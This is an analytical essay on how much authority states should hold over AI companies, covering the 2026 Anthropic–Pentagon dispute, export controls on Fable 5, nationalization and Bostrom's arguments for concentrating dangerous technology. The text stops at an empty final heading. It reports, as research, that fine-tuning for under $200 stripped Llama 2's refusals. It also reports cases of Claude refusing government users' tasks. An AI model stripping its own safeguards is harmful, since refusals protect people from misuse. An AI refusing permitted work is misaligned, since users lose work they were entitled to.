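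John Locke answered the case for undivided authority in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He asked why people who feared one another would agree to put everyone under law except one man, who would keep all his freedom and gain everyone else's strength. They would have to be foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Locke added that a person at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is worse off than a person at the mercy of 100,000 separate men. An AI company may be dangerous, but a government with the same AI also has an army and prisons.

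Locke allowed the executive to act for the public good without legal authority, and sometimes against the law, when an emergency left no time for the legislature to act. But he thought the legislature could limit this power and the people could judge whether a ruler had abused it. He therefore accepted that a society needs a final authority, but denied that any one person should hold it without limits. A president, a legislature and the courts can together have final authority over a company even though none of them has it alone.

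A follower of Hobbes could answer that private parties sometimes grow powerful enough to be the greater danger. If a company's AI could defeat the army, Locke's warning about the lion would apply to the company. How much power the state needs over AI companies therefore depends on how powerful they already are.

### What Anthropic refused

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, fought over this question. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The department gave the company top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited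 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He did not rule them out permanently, and had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance on principle.

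Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

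Anthropic did not agree. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside military work. The economist Noah Smith wrote in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion) that a rigorous ban could put the company out of business by cutting it off from suppliers such as Nvidia and Google. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. It applied only to customers who used Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

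### Two courts and two answers

The government had used two different supply-chain laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for the company, but a month later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes part of the difference to the laws' wording.

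| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a supply-chain risk under the law | "An adversary" that sabotages or subverts a system | "Any person" who sabotages or "otherwise manipulate[s]" a product |
| Whether Anthropic fitted the definition | No, because it was openly enforcing its contract terms in good faith | Yes, because it trained Claude to refuse some tasks, and its motive did not matter |
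| Why the government acted | To punish the company for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Whether the process was fair | No, because the government gave no hearing before it imposed the penalties | Yes, because the department gave prompt notice and a chance to respond |

The courts also gave different weight to what Anthropic could do once the military had the model. Lin found that Anthropic could not access the military's systems after delivery, could not see directly how the department used Claude, and could enforce its limits only through the contract. The government had dropped its earlier claim about a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining complaint was that it could not trust a company that criticised the government in the press.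 Lin also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and were discussing sensitive uses of its newer Mythos model.

The appeals court thought Anthropic's control over training was enough to create a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a critical system might "fail to engage". He cited cases in which Claude had refused tasks from government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. In one 2025 case, the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial version, which has more safeguards than the military one.

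Commanders need to know that their equipment will work. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank that supports the administration, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the uncertainty is a reason to test a model or buy a different one, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier. Under the appeals court's reading of "manipulate", a defence secretary could apply the word to almost any AI developer, because they all shape their models' behaviour in training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a national security designation. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats like foreign sabotage.

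Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court grants one, the military and its contractors can keep excluding Claude from defence work.

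### Thompson's prediction and his claim of right

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made the best-known argument for the government's side. Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson took the comparison literally. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, he wrote, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. He argued that, to the extent that AI is as powerful as those weapons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the military. In his view, either Anthropic would leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the President, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

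This is mainly a prediction about how states behave, and a plausible one, because governments do not usually tolerate private armies. But by late November 2026, neither of Thompson's options had happened. Anthropic still refused the two uses, and the government had neither destroyed the company nor removed its chief executive. This is consistent with Thompson's argument, because he said that current models were obviously not powerful enough to rival the military. But it means he was describing a possible future conflict, so his argument did not show that Hegseth had to act as he did in February.

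Thompson also argued that Amodei has no right to decide how the country uses its military capabilities, because he is unelected and unaccountable to the public. The prediction does not support this claim, since a king who will probably try to crush a rival may not be entitled to. In a passage reproduced by the technology blogger John Gruber (2026), Thompson writes that international law is a function of power and that "might makes right". If that were also true inside a country, a company strong enough to defeat the government would be in the right. Thompson's claim therefore has to rest on the fact that voters chose the President.

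Readers disagreed about what Thompson was defending. Gruber read the column as an argument against rule by corporations, but he reports that the journalist Nilay Patel called it a case for fascism. Gruber also noticed that Congress was absent from the dispute, although it was one of the two bodies Thompson wanted Anthropic to defer to.

Smith agrees with Thompson, though he likes Amodei and dislikes the administration's methods. He argues that a state needs a monopoly on force to carry out its basic functions, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. If one company alone controlled a superintelligence, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth", and if several did, their leaders would be warlords. Smith concludes that AI companies can try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and that "there is simply no third option". Yet he also asks why the government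 does not regulate AI as it regulates weapons. A weapons manufacturer under such rules is still a private company that must obey the law but can decline a contract and does not have to do whatever an official asks.

A company that refuses to sell something has less power than one that commands an army. When Anthropic refused, the department turned to OpenAI. A refusal is more like a veto when there is only one supplier. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and Ukraine had no comparable alternative. This case supports Thompson's argument better than Anthropic's does, because one businessman affected the course of a military operation. If a single company got far ahead in AI, a government would have good reason to make sure the company could not do the same.

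### Contracts, surveillance and missing laws

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, agreed with part of the government's case. In an essay that Smith quotes at length, he wrote that Anthropic's limits felt more like policy than technical constraints, and that the military should probably not accept such terms. But two administrations had accepted them. Ball thought the department should have cancelled the contract and explained why in public. He argued that it had instead threatened the company's other business, and so told every investor and company in America to "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He saw this as an attack on private property, which he considers a core principle of the republic.

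A defender of sovereign power can reply that property exists only because the state protects it, and that governments have often compelled companies to help in wartime. That is true, but compulsion normally has a legal basis and limits that a court can enforce. Ball's objection is strongest against Hegseth's original ban, which tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to defence, and much weaker against a decision to stop buying Claude. Ball later joined a brief to the D.C. Circuit on Anthropic's side, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed one in their personal capacities.

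Amodei accepted in his February statement that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the ban on mass surveillance by arguing that such surveillance is lawful only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but powerful AI could combine them automatically into a picture of anyone's life.

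The phrase "all lawful uses" therefore gives officials the most discretion where Congress has not written any rules. In a January memorandum, Hegseth had ordered the department to put such a clause in all its AI contracts, without a new statute. If Congress passed a law that allowed AI surveillance of this kind and set limits on it, the government would have a much better reply to Anthropic. Until then, a company's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to such surveillance, even though nobody elected the company either. Relying on such refusals is a poor way to protect a country's liberties, because another supplier can sign the contract instead.

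### Who suspended Fable 5

In June the Commerce Department showed the state's power over the same company more clearly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use the models. Anthropic said it cut off Americans too because it could not block only foreigners at such short notice.

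The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about the risk that military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain a product. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that the department used a rule about particular countries to restrict people from every country.

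It was also unclear whether anyone had exported anything. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the model's weights or source code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

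The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has often complained about this. *Harvard Law Review*'s essay responds that the regulations do not count showing a foreigner finished software as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer could work backwards from it to the source code.

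A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. A week later the department lifted the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that in exchange Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work on standards for later models, and to tell officials about malicious use. Congress could have required these sensible conditions of every company, but instead one official negotiated them with one company while its main product was offline.

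Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* observes that the Commerce Department may have to keep issuing private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to write broader safety rules. Such orders leave other companies and the public guessing what the threat is and how to avoid a similar order.

This episode also counts against the claim that AI companies already rival the state. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it within hours. A government that can compel such obedience does not yet need to own the company to overrule it.

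### From elected to entitled

Thompson's claim of right depends on elections, and the Supreme Court considered a similar claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman had won an election, and his officials said the army would run short of weapons without steel. The Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power to issue the order had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

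Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the more influential one. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" between the two. Jackson denied that command of the armed forces also made the president commander of the country's industries, and he suspected that emergency powers would "tend to kindle emergencies". Truman gave the mills back, and the steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

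Under Jackson's test, an official needs authority from a law as well as from an election. In the 2026 disputes, the test partly favours the government. If the D.C. Circuit has read the 2018 supply-chain law correctly, Congress did authorise the military's exclusion of Claude, and the President's legal position was at its strongest. Lin also ruled for the government on Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim, though she found the main measures unlawful for other reasons. The Fable 5 order is more doubtful because it is unclear whether the statute Lutnick cited covers the use of a model over the internet. The pending bill is only weak evidence that the statute does not, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm an existing power.

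In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), Dahl criticised the claim, made by presidents since Andrew Jackson, that their victories gave them a mandate by showing what the people wanted. He argued that a vote for a candidate doesn't reveal which of his policies the voter supports. Ronald Reagan claimed a mandate in 1980 after winning about 51% of the vote, but some people had chosen him mainly because they were tired of Jimmy Carter. Dahl added that voters also elect Congress, so a president has no special right to say what an election meant.

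Trump won slightly less than half of the popular vote in 2024, and the terms of military AI contracts were hardly an issue in the campaign. His election gave him the powers of the presidency, including command of the armed forces. It also made him answerable to the public in a way that Amodei is not, which is a good reason to prefer the government's judgement to the company's on military questions. But the election did not show that voters wanted AI surveillance or unlimited terms of use, and it gave Hegseth no authority beyond what the law allowed him.

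Judges can also weaken Jackson's test by deferring to the executive in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the supply-chain designation while the case continued, partly because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI "during an active military conflict". The court later heard the case in full, so this was not Schmitt's exception. But Anthropic kept losing business for five months before it got a ruling.

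### Nationalization and partial ownership

Ownership would give the state more than final authority over AI companies. Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalize them to keep oligarchs from controlling them. The United States did something similar in December 1917, when President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways under a wartime law. Congress set the owners' compensation, and the companies got their lines back in 1920. Congress went further with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made most nuclear material government property. Both cases show that a democracy can take control of an industry by passing a law, which answers the objection from *Youngstown*.

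A nationalized railway keeps its tracks, but an AI company depends heavily on researchers who can resign. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023 when its board dismissed Altman. A state that took over an AI company would own its computers and models but might lose the people who knew how to improve them.

Nationalization would also remove an outside party that can refuse the government's requests. If the government owned Anthropic, officials would decide among themselves whether to use Claude for mass surveillance, and one fewer institution could stop an official who planned to seize power with AI. Public ownership would leave enormous power with a few officials unless Congress and the courts could supervise them closely, though Ackerman is right that private ownership leaves it with a few rich people.

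Adam Thierer opposes government control of AI in general. The events of June give him a practical argument against nationalization, since the government stopped a product it considered dangerous without owning any of the company. But those events are less helpful to anyone who wants the government to leave AI alone, because they also show how badly it can improvise without proper rules.

Governments can also buy part of a company. In 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel without a seat on its board. That year it also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gave it a veto over decisions such as closing plants but almost no claim on the profits. The non-voting stakes in AI companies that Kalash proposes would resemble the Intel deal. They would do little for sovereignty, because non-voting shares would give the state no control over the companies. A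 golden share in an AI company would serve sovereignty, because it could let the state block a sale to foreigners or the release of a model. Profitable stakes also give a government a financial reason to treat the company leniently.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By the autumn, the administration had chosen neither nationalization nor binding rules. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the Associated Press (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promises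 would not be breaking the law, but it would risk Trump's displeasure, which had already hurt Anthropic.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, will lead the force, which must deliver a report on risks, opportunities and the government's role within 120 days. The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027, and the group had announced no findings by late November. Clayton's reason, that "the risk of not being first is high", appeals more to national greatness than to sovereignty.

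According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, officials expect the group to rely mainly on the industry to manage AI's risks. It will also recommend ways to respond to hacks and other incidents under the government's existing powers. In February the same administration said that no company could set limits on the military's use of AI. A government can insist on its authority over weapons and let companies manage most risks without contradiction, as long as it can step in when they fail. But if the group considers only existing powers, the next intervention could rest on the same uncertain legal basis as the June order.

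Emil Michael, one of the group's vice chairs, is the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum justifying its designation. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling he wrote that soldiers would sleep better knowing "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Hegseth is also a member. Both will help advise the President on how much power the government should have over companies like Anthropic, which they are still fighting in court.

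## The safety argument from keeping danger in fewer hands

If a technology can kill on a large scale, every additional holder is one more party who might use it out of hatred or release it by mistake. The safest number of holders would therefore be as close to one as possible. Someone who mainly fears a disaster will not be reassured by a state having final authority over its AI companies, because the state can still let millions of people use what those companies make.

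That conclusion also assumes that a sole holder would be less dangerous than the many holders it would replace, and that nobody could protect the public well enough once the technology had spread.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball only by luck.

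His main illustration is a different history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret, and others would soon have discovered it anyway. Before governments could ban glass, extortionists, fanatics and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

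Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the worst crimes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
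- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and having fewer holders would not help equally with all of them.

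| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the harm | Would fewer holders help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Yes, if nearly everyone is shut out |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | A few powerful actors gain by attacking | Only if they agree to hold back, or one of them controls the rest |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Little, because the problem is ordinary activity |
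| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people misjudge a risk | Somewhat, because fewer people can make the mistake |

The example of an easily made bomb is therefore the best case for keeping a technology in few hands. The example of two superpowers that are each tempted to strike first supports it less, because the technology is already in very few hands.

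### Policing everyone, and governing every state

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable. He rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and ruinous, though he favours holding back particularly dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. He also doubts that changing people's motives would help much, estimating that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5 or 10%.

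Nobody knows how many would-be destroyers a disaster would require. It might be one or ten thousand. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely, halving the number of would-be destroyers makes a difference only if the required number lies between the new number and the old one. That gap is a factor of two, which covers about 0.3 of the four tenfold steps, or 7.5% of the range.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour, and they can send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would be necessary too, because a pandemic could start in a single state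 that refused to watch its citizens.

This arrangement would concentrate control far more than any licensing scheme for AI. Bostrom adds that the world authority would not have to be democratic to be effective. Under his hypothesis, one superpower could become dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency.

He acknowledges that despots could use such surveillance to prevent revolts, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh those dangers. But he thinks waiting for proof of a black ball could be fatal, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a blogger might publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. One possibility is to build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, with several independent parties having to consent before anyone can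 use it. He concedes that this would still create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

Bostrom also suggests much smaller measures. For example, laboratories could order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of buying their own synthesis machines. That would concentrate control over one dangerous step without restricting the rest of biology. Supporters of concentrated control can defend a measure like this much more easily than the Panopticon.

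### Twenty holders or one

The argument from malice has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that n holders each have a probability p of deliberately causing a disaster over some period, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20 holders each have an independent 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. With only one such holder, it would be 0.5%. With 1,000 holders it would be over 99%, and cutting their number to 500 would still leave it at about 92%. Excluding half of a large group therefore reduces the risk very little, which explains why people who fear a weapon that many could obtain tend to propose drastic controls.

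The comparison assumes that a sole holder is no more likely to misuse the technology than each of the twenty, and that its misuse would do no more harm. Both assumptions are doubtful. The twenty can deter one another and respond if one of them attacks, but nobody could deter a sole holder or respond to its attack. People have also long asked whether secure power corrupts the person who has it.

Suppose that a disaster caused by one of the twenty costs 100, while a sole holder has a 5% chance of misuse and its misuse costs twice as much:

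Twenty holders: 9.5% × 100 = 9.5

One holder: 5% × 200 = 10

The sole holder is now slightly worse, even though it is much less likely to cause any disaster. If several of the twenty might each cause a separate disaster, the expected number of disasters is 20 × 0.5%, or 0.1, and the two arrangements are equal. If the sole holder's misuse does three times as much damage, its expected loss is 15 and it is clearly worse. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the formula cannot settle which arrangement is safer, but it does show that the risk depends on more than the number of holders.

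A holder is also rarely one person. If 20 employees of a single government laboratory each have a 0.5% chance of stealing the weapon, the chance that at least one of them steals it is again 9.5%. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

### Honest mistakes and the unilateralist's curse

Giving more people control of a technology can be dangerous even if all of them mean well. In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two European rabbits because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the resulting plague of rabbits to illustrate how, when any member of a group can act alone, the member who most overestimates the benefits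 decides for everyone.

Let an act have a true value of −1, so that it would do harm. Each actor estimates its value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. A single actor has to be too optimistic by more than one standard deviation to make the mistake, which happens about 16% of the time. With five independent actors, the chance that at least one makes it is:

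1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%

With twenty actors it is about 97%. The jury theorem describes the opposite effect, in which a majority's errors tend to cancel out.

The curse is weaker when the actors make the same mistakes. If all five had identical estimates, they would behave like one actor and the probability would fall back to 16%. If half of the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the probability would be about 41%. Leading AI companies hire many of the same people and read the same research, so their errors are probably far from independent. Shared errors make it less likely that one company will do something foolish that the others would have avoided, but also less likely that any of them will notice a mistake they all make.

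The model doesn't show that a single holder is best. If five actors consider the harmful act and, separately, a good act worth +1, the results depend heavily on the rule they follow.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful act goes ahead | Chance that the good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five may act | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| All five must agree | Under 0.1% | 42% |
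| A majority of five decides | 3% | 97% |

A majority vote beats a single decision-maker on both counts. When all five must agree, a good act is blocked 58% of the time, because the most pessimistic judge decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same curse in reverse and give the United Nations Security Council as an example. Giving many bodies a veto over each AI release to make AI safe would probably block many useful products.

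None of the remedies in their paper requires a monopoly. Actors can share what they know, defer to the law, hold a vote, or demand more evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model, each of four actors should go ahead only if the estimated value is above 1 instead of above zero. In 1974, with no single owner of all the laboratories, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed under common guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

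Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses this concession to argue that society gains more than it loses from people who act without permission. An earlier draft of the Bostrom paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also warned that helping powerful groups act together is not always good. A criminal cartel, for example, is less dangerous if any boss can wreck it by leaving.

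Mavericks have probably done more good than harm in science and politics, where others can usually undo a mistake. That record is less reassuring about a pathogen, because nobody can undo its release. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a good reason to decide collectively about the few acts that are both irreversible and catastrophic, but it does little to justify controlling everything else a technology can do.

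### A cult and a superpower

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, came close to being the kind of group that Bostrom fears. It had plenty of money, trained scientists and a leader who preached the end of the world. In March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had also tried to make botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used to vaccinate animals. None of its biological attacks is known to have killed anyone.

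The Soviet Union had a far more capable programme. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. At least 66 people died, and animals fell ill as far as 50 kilometres downwind. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had failed to replace a filter. The authorities blamed infected meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

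These cases are evidence against the idea that a technology is safe once only governments have it. The cult failed to kill large numbers of people with germs as it intended, while the state killed dozens of its own citizens by accident and hid the cause for 13 years. A state that wants a weapon can make much more of it than a cult, and secrecy lets the state hide careless work from anyone who might object.

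A state programme can also have a malicious insider. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself before any trial, and a panel of the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

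But supporters of concentrated control can also cite Aum's history. Bostrom thinks the cult would probably have used a weapon of mass destruction if it had obtained one. It failed because the laboratory work was difficult, and if AI makes that work easier, the next such group may succeed. The history of biological weapons cannot show what would happen once the work is easier, because so far the people most willing to cause a massacre have mostly lacked the skill.

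The two cases support different policies. The danger from a cult is a reason to restrict access to pathogens, equipment and the most helpful AI models. A secret state programme is instead a reason for inspections, which would be harder to arrange if the state had a monopoly.

### How long AI stays in few hands

A dangerous technology stays in few hands only if it does not leak or get copied. AI spreads most easily through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it put the average gap since 2023 at about three months. The methods differed, so the gap may not have shrunk that much. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is.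 Open-weight models were still behind in the autumn of 2026, but neither estimate suggests that a lead lasts for years.

People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used one graphics processor and less than $200 to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with most of the harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June 2026 because the model ran on servers the company controlled. No government could have done that to a model already on thousands of private computers.

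A country that restricts only its own closed models delays the spread of a dangerous ability by about as long as open models take to catch up. To delay it further, the government would have to stop companies from publishing weights, including companies in other countries. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. A proposal to restrict one company's product can therefore turn into a demand for worldwide control.

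Enforcing a monopoly on dangerous AI gets harder over time. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay on an online forum, supports a monopoly but points out that better algorithms keep making it cheaper to train a model of any given ability. Authorities would at first have to watch only a few giant data centres, but later many smaller ones. The essay concludes that governments should act early, before enforcement becomes both more invasive and less effective. A sceptic could instead conclude that a policy which needs more surveillance every year will either fail or become intolerable.

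But even a few months can be useful. If a closed model shows that AI can find security flaws in hospital software, hospitals can work on fixing them before an open model can find them too. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a period an adaptation buffer. Keeping the technology in few hands is then meant to give everyone else time to prepare.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would make preparation the main policy. He fears that AI could kill people or permanently take power from them, but he also distrusts any plan that puts one group in charge. In *d/acc*, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", Buterin (2025) wants people to speed up protective technologies much more than those that help an attacker, and to favour protections that do not depend on a central authority.

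Better air filters would slow a pandemic, whether a cult or a state released the pathogen or it spread naturally from bats. Secure software protects its users from both criminals and their own government. Buterin puts protective technologies like these at the centre of his programme. Bostrom similarly advises speeding up protective inventions, but presents this as one partial remedy.

Matt Clifford, who helped lead the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin. Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, set up a programme for start-ups inspired by Buterin's essay.

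The forum essay replies that defence would have to work in every domain. Strong cryptography does not help against a biological virus. Suppose there are ten kinds of weapon, and society has a 95% chance of developing an adequate defence against each. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one fails. The essay's examples include mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, against which existing medical defences might not work.

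The author adds that attackers can choose the weakest point. Releasing two pandemics at once may cost little more than releasing one, while preparing for both costs a great deal. If a country spends hundreds of billions of dollars on interceptors for nuclear missiles, an enemy can put a bomb in a shipping container instead.

The same arithmetic applies to a monopoly. If its holder has a 5% chance each year of losing control of the technology through theft, leaks or rediscovery, the chance of losing it within ten years is also 40%. A monopoly offers little protection once somebody has published the weights, but defences such as vaccine factories remain useful.

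One commenter on the essay rejects the search for safety through monopoly. The commenter argues that rulers began to respect ordinary people when a peasant could learn to shoot a knight, and that people keep their freedom only as long as they can threaten the powerful. The commenter is right to be suspicious of the essay's hope that a few all-powerful people would be generous because they would give up so little by it. But guns are a poor model for pathogens, because a peasant could aim a gun at a knight, while a plague released by a peasant would mostly kill other peasants.

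Besides defence, Buterin proposes legal liability for those who build, deploy or use AI, and a global "soft pause" that would work through industrial AI hardware, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. Somebody would have to control the pause, so even the best-known decentralised plan includes a small amount of central control for emergencies, though this power would be much narrower than ownership of the world's only advanced AI.

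### Thiel's objection

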